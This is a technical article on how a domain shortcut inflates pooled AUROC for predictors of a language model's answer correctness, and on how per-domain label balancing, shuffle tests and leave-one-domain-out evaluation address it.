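# Balancing domains and correct-answer rates in training data for predictors of what a language model knows

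## What a self-knowledge predictor learns from pooled datasets

A self-knowledge predictor is a classifier that estimates the probability that a particular language model answers a given question correctly. Developers use these estimates to decide whether a system should answer, decline, or pass the question to a stronger model or a person. Some predictors, called probes, are small classifiers that take as input the language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes a text. Others are language models, sometimes copies of the model in question, with extra training to make these predictions.

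A self-knowledge predictor needs examples of a model's successes and failures, which come from benchmarks, public sets of questions with known answers. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) gave a model each question, saved its activations at the question's last token (a word or a piece of one), let it answer, and recorded a 1 if the answer matched the reference and a 0 if it didn't. Longer answers need more flexible marking, so in *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) had a second language model mark them with access to the reference answers. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) drew 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they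 added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data.

Predictors also differ in what they receive. A question-only predictor gets the question, or the activations it produces, and estimates whether the model will answer correctly before the model has written anything. Kadavath and colleagues call this estimate P(IK), for "I know". An answer-reading predictor gets the question and one proposed answer, and estimates whether that answer is right, which they call P(True). Xiao and colleagues found that prediction improved when they added the model's final choice to the question, and improved again when they added the full response, whose phrasing provides further hints. But both kinds of predictor receive the question, so both can pick up on where it came from.

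### Terms and measures

A domain is a group of questions that a developer treats as one unit when balancing training data: all of a trivia benchmark, say, or only the history questions in a general exam. Base accuracy is the share of a domain's questions that the language model answers correctly. If a model gets 93 of 100 school maths problems right, its base accuracy there is 93%. The range in practice is very wide. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, sampled 100 answers per question from three models on seven benchmarks and measured these averages:

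| Benchmark | Kind of question | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | hard factual questions | 1.9% | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| TriviaQA | trivia | 48.8% | 60.4% | 65.1% |
| GSM8K | school maths word problems | 93.3% | 93.6% | 95.8% |
| MATH-500 | harder maths problems | 90.1% | 83.0% | 95.7% |
| AIME | competition maths | 47.3% | 21.0% | 69.1% |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 70.1% | 79.4% | 84.4% |
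| GPQA | harder exam questions | 43.6% | 49.7% | 67.0% |

One measure of a predictor's quality is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.8 means the correct example scores higher four times out of five, and 0.5 is chance. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the examples, so a predictor can have an excellent AUROC even if its probabilities are badly wrong.

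A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the answers are correct. For example, of 100 answers that it scores at 90%, about 90 should be right. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a predictor that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25.

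### What pooling adds, and how a predictor can exploit it

Developers pool benchmarks because a predictor trained on one often fails on others. Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia-trained probe also worked on questions about cities and birth years but stayed near chance on GSM8K. Kadavath and colleagues got better results on GSM8K when they trained on four other tasks instead of trivia alone. Pooling also supplies both correct and incorrect answers. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct gets almost nothing right on SimpleQA and almost nothing wrong on GSM8K, so combining them provides many examples of each.

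Because Olmo's accuracy differs so much between benchmarks, a predictor can score well on pooled data just by recognising which benchmark a question comes from. Suppose the pool has equal numbers of questions from SimpleQA, TriviaQA and GSM8K, and the predictor always outputs Olmo's base accuracy on the question's benchmark, which is 1.9%, 48.8% and 93.3% respectively. About 48% of the pooled examples are correct, so the pool looks well balanced. Based on the accuracies in the table, this predictor's Brier score on the pool is 0.11, against 0.25 for a constant guess. Its AUROC on the pool is 0.91, and its calibration is perfect. Within each benchmark, however, its AUROC is exactly 0.5, because it gives every question the same score.

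A predictor trained on pooled datasets can learn the domain shortcut, which means predicting correctness from a domain's base accuracy instead of from the individual question. Pooled AUROC can hide this because it averages comparisons within groups and comparisons across groups. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) writes out this split for repeated answers to the same question. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) treats pooled AUROC as unreliable when the parts of a benchmark differ in difficulty.

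A predictor can easily get the information it needs to identify a question's dataset and predict from that dataset's correct-answer rate, though no real predictor does only this. In the related field of malicious-prompt detection, *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset from a language model's raw activations with 86% to 89% accuracy. A probe on such activations therefore probably has easy access to a question's source.

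*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) provides the closest evidence for self-knowledge predictors. It tests how much of a probe's success requires access to the language model. The study encoded each question with a separate text model of 22.7 million parameters, too small to hold much knowledge, and trained a classifier on those encodings to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. Across six datasets, the classifier reached AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.83. The highest was on ParaRel, a set of factual prompts in 31 subject areas, in many of which LLaMA answers almost all or almost none of the prompts correctly. The domain shortcut doesn't account for all of the classifier's performance, since the small model can also detect yes-or-no questions, which are easier to guess correctly.

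A further test on ParaRel isolates the effect of domain better. A probe on LLaMA's own activations had an AUROC of 0.89 when the test questions came from the same subject areas as the training questions, and 0.70 when they came from areas absent from training. The tiny text model's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. The two tests use different questions, so some of the decline may come from the new areas being harder to predict in general. But drops this large are hard to explain unless both classifiers relied on subject-area averages.

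The shortcut can make predictions worse on a new domain. If the lookup above treats AIME problems like GSM8K problems because both are mathematics, it predicts 93% for every one. Olmo gets 47% of them right, so the Brier score is 0.46, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

### Does base accuracy count as self-knowledge?

There is a decent case that a model's accuracy on a benchmark counts as knowledge about that model. In the AIME row of the table, the three models score 47%, 21% and 69%. The benchmark is the same, so the differences come from the models, and knowing that Qwen3-8B fails about four in five of these problems is knowing something about Qwen3-8B. Using the figure is also statistically sound. If all we know about a question is that it comes from AIME, 21% is the best estimate of Qwen3-8B's chance of answering it correctly. A predictor that ignored this would do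 worse wherever users send the same mixture of questions as the training pool. A service with stable traffic could reasonably use the figure to send competition maths to a stronger model. The argument is weaker for SimpleQA and GSM8K, where all three models score within a few points of each other and the number mostly describes the benchmark.

Seo and colleagues take the opposite view. They imagine a model that is weak on history in general but knows a good deal about Abraham Lincoln. A person in that position would notice that they can answer a question about Lincoln. A predictor that relies on the domain wrongly predicts that the model does not know the answer, on exactly the question where a forecast would have been useful.

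Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, point out that a model may become more reliable by judging its chances from how hard a task looks, without drawing on its own knowledge. Their measurements also show that high accuracy can make a model's self-knowledge look better than it is. They asked models trivia questions and, separately, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's claims about what it knew matched its actual results 90.7% of the time, the best of three commercial models. But it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have matched better by saying "Yes" every time. On a measure that corrects for a general tendency to say "Yes" or "No", it came last of the three.

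A stricter standard counts only knowledge that outsiders lack. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) treats a model's predictions about itself as introspection only to the extent that they go beyond what a nearly identical model could predict about it. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes private signals from public features of a question, and lists the domain among the public ones. Base accuracy doesn't meet this standard, because anyone with the graded answers can compute it.

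Nearly everything else also fails the stricter standard or passes it narrowly. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B to predict its own success on MMLU and Qwen2.5-72B to do the same, and the two reached 77.6% and 78.2% accuracy. Always predicting "correct" would have done about as well, since Llama3-70B gets 78.3% of MMLU right. Ashuach and colleagues, using AUROC, found that probes on a model's own activations mostly did no better than probes on another model's activations. The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, which lets one stand in for the other. Where only one model was right, a model's own activations had an advantage of roughly 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics.

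Kadavath and colleagues had found a similarly small effect. They compared two models on trivia questions that only one of them could answer. Each model's average P(IK) was five to seven points higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other got right. Private knowledge therefore seems to exist, at least for facts, but it is slight, so a predictor that shows none is not necessarily relying on the domain shortcut.

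A more useful requirement is that the predictor separate the questions a model will get right from those it will get wrong within the same domain. It can do this with public information, for instance by noticing that a question concerns an obscure person. It cannot do this from base accuracy alone, which is the same for every question in the domain. This requirement is the one that matters for balancing, however self-knowledge is defined, because changing the proportions in the training data can remove the reward for knowing the domain but cannot make public information private.

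### The choices in balancing

Removing that reward first requires deciding what counts as a domain. The dataset is the obvious unit, but MMLU, for example, covers 57 subjects, and a predictor can learn each subject's accuracy as easily as a whole dataset's. Smaller domains contain fewer examples, though. Yang and colleagues' MMLU training split has 1,531 questions, about 27 per subject.

Global label balancing makes correct and incorrect examples equally frequent over the whole pool, and domain-size balancing gives every domain the same number of examples. The three-benchmark pool above already has equal domain sizes and is within two points of an even split between labels, but the lookup still scored 0.91. Per-domain label balancing targets the shortcut directly by equalising correct and incorrect examples inside every domain, which makes every base accuracy in the training data 50%.

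Balancing correct and incorrect answers can be difficult when a model rarely answers correctly. At 1.9% accuracy, a thousand SimpleQA questions yield about 19 correct answers. Subsampling, which discards examples until the proportions are right, would keep only about 38 of the thousand. Reweighting keeps them all and scales their losses, but then 19 examples carry half of the domain's influence on training. Cencerrado and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing datasets on which their models scored in the middle range, which is sensible for a study but not always possible for a product.

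Pooled AUROC can fall after balancing simply because the predictor can no longer use the shortcut, so the informative measures are AUROC within each domain and performance on held-out domains, which contribute no training examples.

A predictor trained only on data with 50% base accuracy will give scores centred near 50% on SimpleQA, where Olmo's true accuracy is 2%. Prior correction fixes this by shifting the predictor's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), to match the real base accuracy. Estimating that accuracy for a new domain requires grading some answers.

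## Measuring how much of a score comes from the domain

A useful test for the domain shortcut gives different results for a predictor that looks up domains and one that judges individual questions. Developers should run each test on two predictors, one trained on the original pool and one on the balanced pool, using the same test questions for both. If the questions differ, a change in the score may have nothing to do with balancing. Most of these tests rely on splitting pooled AUROC into two parts with simple arithmetic.

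### Pairs inside a domain and pairs across domains

AUROC can be computed as the share of correct–incorrect pairs that the predictor ranks correctly, with a tie counting as half. In some pairs both answers come from the same domain, and in the rest they come from different domains. Pooled AUROC is therefore a weighted average of the AUROCs of those two sets:

pooled AUROC = w × within-domain AUROC + (1 − w) × between-domain AUROC

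The weight w is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which both answers come from the same domain. A domain with C correct and I incorrect answers has C × I such pairs, so w is the sum of C × I over all domains, divided by the product of the total numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

Medical statisticians separated the two parts before anyone tested language models this way. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) distinguished between pairs of patients at the same treatment centre and pairs at different centres. They argued that same-centre pairs matter most when doctors use a model to decide whom to treat within a centre. Likewise, a service that answers only medical questions gains nothing from a predictor's ability to tell medicine from trivia.

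The weight w is usually small. If the pool has D domains of equal size, w is at most 1/D, and it equals 1/D only when every domain has the same base accuracy. If MMLU's 57 subjects were equal-sized domains, at least 98% of the pairs would contain questions from two different subjects.

### A predictor that knows only the domain

Suppose three domains have 1,000 questions each and the language model's base accuracies are 90%, 50% and 10%. The pool has 1,500 correct and 1,500 incorrect answers, which form 2.25 million pairs:

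| | Incorrect answers from the 90% domain (100) | Incorrect answers from the 50% domain (500) | Incorrect answers from the 10% domain (900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from the 90% domain (900) | 90,000 | 450,000 | 810,000 |
| Correct answers from the 50% domain (500) | 50,000 | 250,000 | 450,000 |
| Correct answers from the 10% domain (100) | 10,000 | 50,000 | 90,000 |

The diagonal cells hold the pairs that lie inside one domain. They add up to 430,000, or 19% of the total.

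On this pool, the lookup predictor outputs 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, and its within-domain AUROC is again 0.5. It correctly ranks all 1.71 million pairs above the diagonal, where the correct answer comes from the easier domain, and misranks the 110,000 pairs below it. Its between-domain AUROC is therefore 0.940, and its pooled AUROC is 0.191 × 0.5 + 0.809 × 0.940 = 0.856.

Its calibration error (the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency) is zero over the whole pool and within each domain, and its Brier score is 0.143. Neither pooled AUROC nor calibration can reveal the shortcut, because a predictor that uses it does well on both.

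Pooled AUROC can also favour the wrong predictor. Suppose a second predictor ranks 70% of pairs correctly, both within and across domains. Although it has some ability to distinguish questions in the same domain, which the lookup lacks, its pooled AUROC is only 0.70, compared with the lookup's 0.856. Even if the lookup kept its ordering of the domains and also ranked every pair within a domain perfectly, its pooled AUROC would rise only to 0.951.

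### Published decompositions

Several papers from 2026 apply this decomposition to language models, though most use groups much smaller than a domain. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* and a study by Yigit Utku Bulut group answers by question, and two papers on AI agents group attempts by task. The formula holds for any grouping, so these papers show that pooled AUROC can hide weak discrimination inside groups. Their numbers don't apply to domains, because when each question is its own group, a far smaller share of pairs falls inside a group and the test is harsher. A predictor that sees only the question gives every attempt at it the same score, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5, even if it predicts very well which history questions a model will get right.

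*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* tested whether five models' confidence in each next token predicted if their answers were correct, using questions from two years of the AIME competition and from GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test. One confidence measure was the logit gap, the difference in logit between the most likely and twentieth most likely next tokens, averaged over the response. Its AUROC was 0.583 on pairs of answers to the same question and 0.801 on pairs from different questions. On average, 99.05% of pairs came from different questions, so the AUROC over all pairs was 0.799. AUROC was higher on different-question pairs in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure.

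Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, rebuilt a published probe that predicts success from a model's activations after the first four tokens of its answer. The data were 256 attempts at each of 128 maths problems by a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On a subset with eight attempts per problem, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. When Bulut compared only attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, the AUROC was 0.496. A score based only on how often the model's other attempts at the problem had succeeded reached 0.981 on the pooled test.

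Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, show the same gap. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 80,036 runs of a coding agent. A predictor that read the first five turns of each run had an AUROC of 0.686 on pooled runs and 0.543 on runs of the same task by the same model. A lookup of each task's failure rate had an AUROC of 0.945 on pooled runs and 0.500 on runs of the same task by the same model.

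*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* is the closest match to the domain problem. It groups questions by benchmark split, and the four splits cover audio, images and combinations of the two. Accuracy ranges from about 40% on one split to over 80% on another. With the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5, Self-Probing, which asks the model how likely its answer is to be right, scored 0.698 on the pooled questions and 0.656 as an average over the four splits. The paper's own method scored 0.650 pooled and 0.660 averaged, so it was behind Self-Probing on the pooled questions but slightly ahead on the average.

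That drop of 0.04 is modest, but Self-Probing is not trained on the four parts' accuracies. A trained predictor has more opportunity to learn them, so its drop could well be larger.

In the same paper, Self-Probing on Gemini answers was well calibrated after a calibration step for each part, but it discriminated weakly. It had the lowest calibration error of any method, 0.007, but an average AUROC of only 0.58.

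### The domain-only baseline

The easiest test is to build the lookup deliberately, by computing the language model's base accuracy on each domain's training questions and assigning that number to every test question in the domain. Its pooled AUROC and Brier score show how well a predictor can do from the domain alone. In the three-domain example, a trained predictor with a Brier score of 0.14 has learned almost nothing beyond the domain, while a score of 0.12 would be an improvement of about a sixth over the lookup.

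Among scores that depend only on the domain, one that ranks domains by their true accuracy has the highest possible pooled AUROC. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) derives the same upper bound for a checker of medical statements that is given only part of its input.

The domain accuracies should come from the training questions. If they come from the test questions, leaving out the one being scored, every incorrect answer gets a higher score than every correct one in the same domain. This happens because removing a correct answer slightly lowers the domain's accuracy, and removing an incorrect one raises it. Bulut points out this effect for repeated attempts at a question. In the three-domain example, it would lower the baseline's pooled AUROC from 0.856 to 0.76, so a trained predictor with an AUROC of 0.80 would seem to beat the baseline when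 it is actually worse.

Simple baselines of this kind have beaten trained predictors. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied 6,727 runs by 17 models on tasks in ten domains. A baseline that used only a task's domain and its difficulty tier, which the benchmark's creators had assigned in advance, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.826, while predictors that read part of the run reached 0.732 to 0.752.

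The idea extends to other easy clues. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to state, at every step, its confidence that it would eventually succeed. A baseline that used only the step number and the length of the output scored higher than the trained confidence in two of three environments (0.787 versus 0.681 and 0.855 versus 0.722) and lower in the third (0.799 versus 0.850). A baseline that uses the question's text can detect shortcuts that a domain label misses.

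### AUROC inside each domain

The next step is to compute AUROC separately for each domain and report every value along with their plain average. The within-domain AUROC in the formula instead weights each domain by its number of correct–incorrect pairs. In the three-domain example, the domain with 50% correct answers would get 58% of the weight. Larger domains also get more weight, since doubling a domain's size quadruples its pairs. The choice of average can change the result, as it does for the logit gap in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, where the same-question AUROC is 0.583 with pair weights and 0.615 with equal weights.

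An unweighted average across domains gives noisy domain scores as much weight as precise ones. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured how well 33 models' confidence separated their right and wrong answers in six groups of MMLU subjects. Half of the 198 combinations of model and subject group had 20 or fewer errors, and the median 95% interval for AUROC was 0.202 wide. The widest intervals were mainly for highly accurate models, which make few errors.

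Developers can estimate this noise before they start. With C correct and I incorrect answers, the AUROC of an uninformative score varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √((C + I + 1) / (12 × C × I)), the single-group case of a formula that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use. With 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers, the standard deviation is 0.018. With 19 correct and 981 incorrect, which is about what Olmo gets on a thousand SimpleQA questions, it is 0.067, so an AUROC of 0.60 on those questions would be hard to tell from chance. AUROC is undefined for a domain where every answer is correct or every answer is wrong, and developers should report how many domains they excluded for that reason.

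The choice of domains also affects these results. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, subjects in the same group were no more alike in how well confidence worked than subjects from different groups. Broad domains such as "science" can contain as much variation as they account for, so repeating the calculation with smaller domains is worthwhile if there are enough questions.

### Separating domain knowledge from question knowledge

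Between-domain AUROC measures more than the shortcut, because a predictor that judges individual questions well will also rank many cross-domain pairs correctly. Shuffling the labels separates the two effects. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues shuffle outcomes among runs of the same task to find the within-task AUROC expected by chance. For domains, the same procedure keeps the predictor's scores fixed, randomly reassigns the correct and incorrect labels inside each domain, recomputes pooled AUROC, and averages it over many shuffles.

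Shuffling within each domain breaks the link between a question's score and its outcome but leaves the domain's accuracy and score distribution unchanged. The average pooled AUROC over shuffles therefore measures how well the predictor does from differences between domains alone. A predictor that only looks up each domain's accuracy scores 0.856 before and after shuffling. A good predictor should have a clearly higher AUROC before shuffling than after, and its shuffled AUROC should fall if balancing has removed domain information from its scores.

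Another check is to train a small classifier to guess the domain from the predictor's score alone. For the three-domain lookup it would always succeed, since each domain has its own score. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time. With an ideal predictor, which outputs 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every incorrect one, the classifier could still succeed 60% of the time by guessing the 90% domain after a 1 and the 10% domain after a 0. The success rate in this example should therefore be compared with 60%, because whether an answer is correct already gives some information about its domain.

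Running the classifier separately on correct and incorrect answers gives a cleaner result. The ideal predictor gives all correct answers the same score, so the classifier can do no better on them than always naming the most common domain. The lookup's scores still identify the domain if every domain has a different base accuracy. Realistic predictors fall between the two, so the useful comparison is the classifier's success rate before and after balancing. A low success rate doesn't prove that a predictor ignores the domain, since a lookup gives the same score to two domains with equal base accuracy.

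The classifier should take the predictor's score as input, not the language model's activations, because the activations can contain domain information that the predictor doesn't use. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the malicious-prompt study, removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source dataset lowered overall performance on datasets left out of training by only 1.75 percentage points. For individual datasets, the change ranged from a gain of 21.4 points to a loss of 34.4.

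### Leaving one domain out

The shuffle test can't show how a predictor came to give one domain higher scores. It may have memorised the domain's accuracy or learned a useful clue, such as that the questions concern obscure people. Leave-one-domain-out testing helps distinguish these by training the predictor on all domains except one, testing it on that one, and repeating until each domain has been held out. Memorised accuracies don't help with a domain that was absent from training, while a useful clue may still work. Choices such as which layer a probe reads should also be made without the held-out domain. Closely related domains may need to be held out together. A predictor trained on MATH-500 has already been trained on competition-style maths, so leaving out only AIME is a weak test.

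An evaluation should report AUROC, Brier score, and the average predicted probability next to the actual base accuracy for each held-out domain. Comparing the last two shows whether the predictor's probabilities are about right on average in an unfamiliar domain.

Held-out scores shouldn't be pooled across domains. Suppose the lookup scores every question in a held-out domain with the average accuracy of the other two. The 90% domain then gets a score of 0.3, the 50% domain 0.5 and the 10% domain 0.7. AUROC is still 0.5 inside each domain, but pooling the scores gives 0.144, because leaving out an easy domain lowers the average of the rest. Pooling makes the predictor look much worse than chance, though it has no information about individual questions.

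A milder version occurs even within a single dataset, because predictors trained on different parts of the data can use different scales. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements in model output, tested methods on one part of the data at a time. On a dataset of long-form questions, one method had the highest average AUROC across the parts, 0.731. Pooling the scores from all parts lowered its AUROC to 0.688, behind another method at 0.728.

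A poor result on a held-out domain could mean that the predictor relied on the shortcut or that the domain is hard to predict. Seo and colleagues' ParaRel test had this ambiguity. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) handles it better. On the same test questions in each of nine languages, it compares probes trained on English, on several languages together and on the test language itself. If the same comparison were made across domains, the probe trained on the test domain would show how predictable that domain is when a probe has seen examples of it.

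### Test proportions and confidence intervals

Only the training data should be balanced. The test set should keep each domain's natural proportion of correct and incorrect answers, since users will encounter those proportions. Balancing the test set would lower the lookup's pooled AUROC to 0.5 and raise its Brier score from 0.143 to 0.357, even though the predictor had not changed. It would also make predictors trained on balanced data look better than they would in use, because their scores centre on 50%, and it would hide whether prior correction had worked. Within-domain AUROC doesn't depend on the label proportions, apart from noise, so balancing the test set for that metric would only discard data.

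If the data contain several attempts at each question, all attempts at the same question must go in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the predictor can memorise a test question's success rate from attempts at it in the training data.

Confidence intervals should reflect the number of domains as well as the number of questions. The usual bootstrap resamples questions with replacement and recomputes the score many times, which shows how much the score depends on the choice of questions. It gives little information about performance on a new domain, because every resample contains the same domains. Resampling whole domains addresses this by varying which domains are included.

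The agent papers do the same with tasks. Hathidara notes that in a part of the study where the bootstrap drew individual steps, the intervals understate the uncertainty because steps from the same run share an outcome. When comparing two balancing methods, it's better to use the same draws for both and compute an interval for the difference, since some domains are hard for every predictor.

This approach needs a reasonable number of domains. With only three, one draw in nine consists of the same domain three times, so it is better to report the three results individually.

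## What each kind of balancing changes in the training objective

A balancing scheme removes the domain shortcut only if it changes the weight of correct answers relative to incorrect ones separately for each domain. Bayes' rule shows this for an ideal predictor, one with unlimited training data and enough flexibility to fit any pattern. Real predictors only approximate this ideal, but a scheme that leaves the shortcut in place even for an ideal predictor is unlikely to remove it for a small probe.

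### Two terms in the log-odds

For a question x in a domain d with base accuracy b, Bayes' rule splits the log-odds of a correct answer, the logarithm of its odds p/(1 − p), into two terms:

log-odds of a correct answer = log[b / (1 − b)] + log[P(x | correct, d) / P(x | incorrect, d)]

Here x is the predictor's input, such as the question's text or the language model's activations. The base-accuracy term, log[b / (1 − b)], is the same for every question in the domain. The question term is the log of a likelihood ratio, which compares how common inputs like x are among the domain's correctly answered questions with how common they are among its incorrectly answered ones. A ratio of 3 means the question looks easy for its domain, and a ratio of 1/3 means it looks hard.

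These are the resulting probabilities of a correct answer in the example with base accuracies of 90%, 50% and 10%:

| Base accuracy | Easy-looking question (ratio 3) | Neutral question (ratio 1) | Hard-looking question (ratio 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 90% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 4% |

Ordinary training minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome, which is lowest on average when the predictor gives the true probability. A predictor that can infer the domain from x therefore learns the whole table, including the base-accuracy term, because that term also reduces its loss. In the table, a hard-looking question from the 90% domain scores 75% and an easy-looking one from the 10% domain scores 25%. Those probabilities are correct for these domains, but the hard-looking question scores higher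 only because of its domain.

### How weights shift the log-odds

Suppose a developer multiplies the loss on correct answers in a domain by w₁ and the loss on incorrect answers by w₀. If the true probability of a correct answer is p and the predictor outputs q, its expected loss on the question is

−[w₁ × p × log q + w₀ × (1 − p) × log(1 − q)]

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives q/(1 − q) = (w₁/w₀) × p/(1 − p). In logarithms, this is

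learned log-odds = true log-odds + log(w₁/w₀)

The same result holds for a predictor trained on squared error (the Brier score). The formula depends only on the ratio of the two weights, so if a developer doubles both weights in a domain, the domain counts for more in the total loss, but the best prediction for each of its questions stays the same.

Discarding examples has the same effect as weighting them, with w₁ and w₀ replaced by the fractions of examples kept. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) treats weighting, duplicating and deleting examples as alternative ways to reach the same proportions. The choice among them matters for a finite dataset, but not for this derivation.

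Statisticians know the single-domain version well. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, discuss 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. If a researcher keeps every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, a logistic regression of the right form still estimates every coefficient correctly except the intercept, the constant added to every log-odds. A flexible predictor trained on pooled domains in effect learns a separate intercept for each domain, and together these intercepts are the domain shortcut. Removing the shortcut requires shifting each domain's intercept by a different amount.

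### The four schemes compared

In the table below, n is the number of questions in a domain, b is the domain's base accuracy, and a is the accuracy over the whole pool.

| Scheme | Weight on correct answers | Weight on incorrect answers | Base-accuracy term after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 1 | 1 | log[b / (1 − b)] |
| Domain-size balancing | 1/n | 1/n | log[b / (1 − b)] |
| Global label balancing | 1/(2a) | 1/(2(1 − a)) | log[b / (1 − b)] − log[a / (1 − a)] |
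| Per-domain label balancing | 1/(2b) | 1/(2(1 − b)) | 0 |

Domain-size balancing gives every answer in a domain the same weight, whether correct or incorrect, so the log-odds of a correct answer within that domain don't change. It can still make the whole pool look better balanced. Suppose 10,000 questions come from a domain where 90% of answers are correct and 1,000 come from a domain where 10% are. Then 83% of the pool is correct, and equalising the domain sizes lowers that to 50%. The ideal predictor still learns 90% for the first domain and 10% for the second.

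Global label balancing adds the same constant to the ideal predictor's log-odds for every question. In the 90/50/10 example, half the pool is already correct, so every weight is 1 and nothing changes. If three equally large domains instead have base accuracies of 90%, 80% and 40%, the pool is 70% correct, and global label balancing lowers the ideal predictions for their average-looking questions to 79%, 63% and 22%. The distances between domains in log-odds stay the same. Adding a constant never changes a ranking, so global label balancing doesn't change any of the ideal predictor's AUROCs, whether pooled, within-domain or between-domain.

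*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports counts for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men have blond hair. Giving blond and non-blond photographs equal total weight raises those shares to about 65% and 11%, so identifying the person's sex would still help a classifier predict hair color.

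Per-domain label balancing weights correct and incorrect answers by a different ratio in each domain. In the 90% domain, correct answers get a weight of 0.56 and incorrect answers a weight of 5, and the 10% domain uses the reverse. The shift exactly cancels the base-accuracy term, so every row of the first table becomes 75%, 50% and 25%. An easy-looking question from the hardest domain now scores above a hard-looking question from the easiest one. The lookup's best output is now 50% for every question.

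The domains only need to end up at the same accuracy, which doesn't have to be 50%. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021), Makar, Packer and colleagues weight each example by P(label) × P(group) / P(label, group), where the group could be an image's background. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) uses P(label) / P(label | group), which is the same number. This weight would move the domains at 90%, 80% and 40% to 70% and leave their total weights unchanged. The predictions differ from those under 50% balancing only by a constant shift in log-odds.

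Per-domain label balancing cannot raise the within-domain AUROC of an ideal predictor that recognises domains, because the shift is constant inside a domain and the predictor therefore ranks that domain's questions identically under all four schemes. If balancing improves a real predictor's within-domain AUROC, the predictor's limits must be the reason. For example, a small probe may have been using much of its capacity to fit differences between domains, leaving less for differences between questions. Elkan makes the related point that changing the class proportions changes only the base-rate estimate of Bayesian classifiers, which model each class separately.

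### Single-dataset probes and evidence from other classifiers

Developers of correctness probes use label weights, often with one probe per dataset. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each combination of language model and dataset to predict whether the intermediate answers in a chain of reasoning were right. They multiplied the loss on correct answers by the ratio of incorrect to correct examples and by a tuning factor, α. The ratio cancels the effect of the dataset's base accuracy, and α shifts every predicted log-odds by log α.

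With one dataset, global and per-domain label balancing are the same. They differ when someone pools datasets and computes a single ratio for the pool, though the code for the loss can look identical. Ashuach and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes with "balanced class weights", a common software option that calculates weights from whatever data it receives, so on a pooled dataset it performs global label balancing.

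In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a generated task will be neither too easy nor too hard for a target model. They built a separate training set for each domain and target model and balanced the labels within it. For maths and code, they discarded examples until the two labels were equally common. For software tasks, they had only 362 positive examples and 1,395 negative ones, so they kept all the examples and reweighted the loss.

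Direct comparisons of global and per-domain weights come from other kinds of classifier. Idrissi and colleagues tested balancing on four image and text benchmarks and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and attribute that a classifier handles worst. Average worst-group accuracy across the benchmarks was 73.5% without balancing, 76.2% with reweighting by class, and 78.4% with reweighting by combination of class and attribute. Reweighting by class corresponds to global label balancing, and reweighting by combination corresponds to per-domain label balancing plus domain-size balancing. Global balancing probably helped here partly because accuracy depends on a 50% cut-off, and shifting all scores by a constant moves examples across it even when their ranking stays the same.

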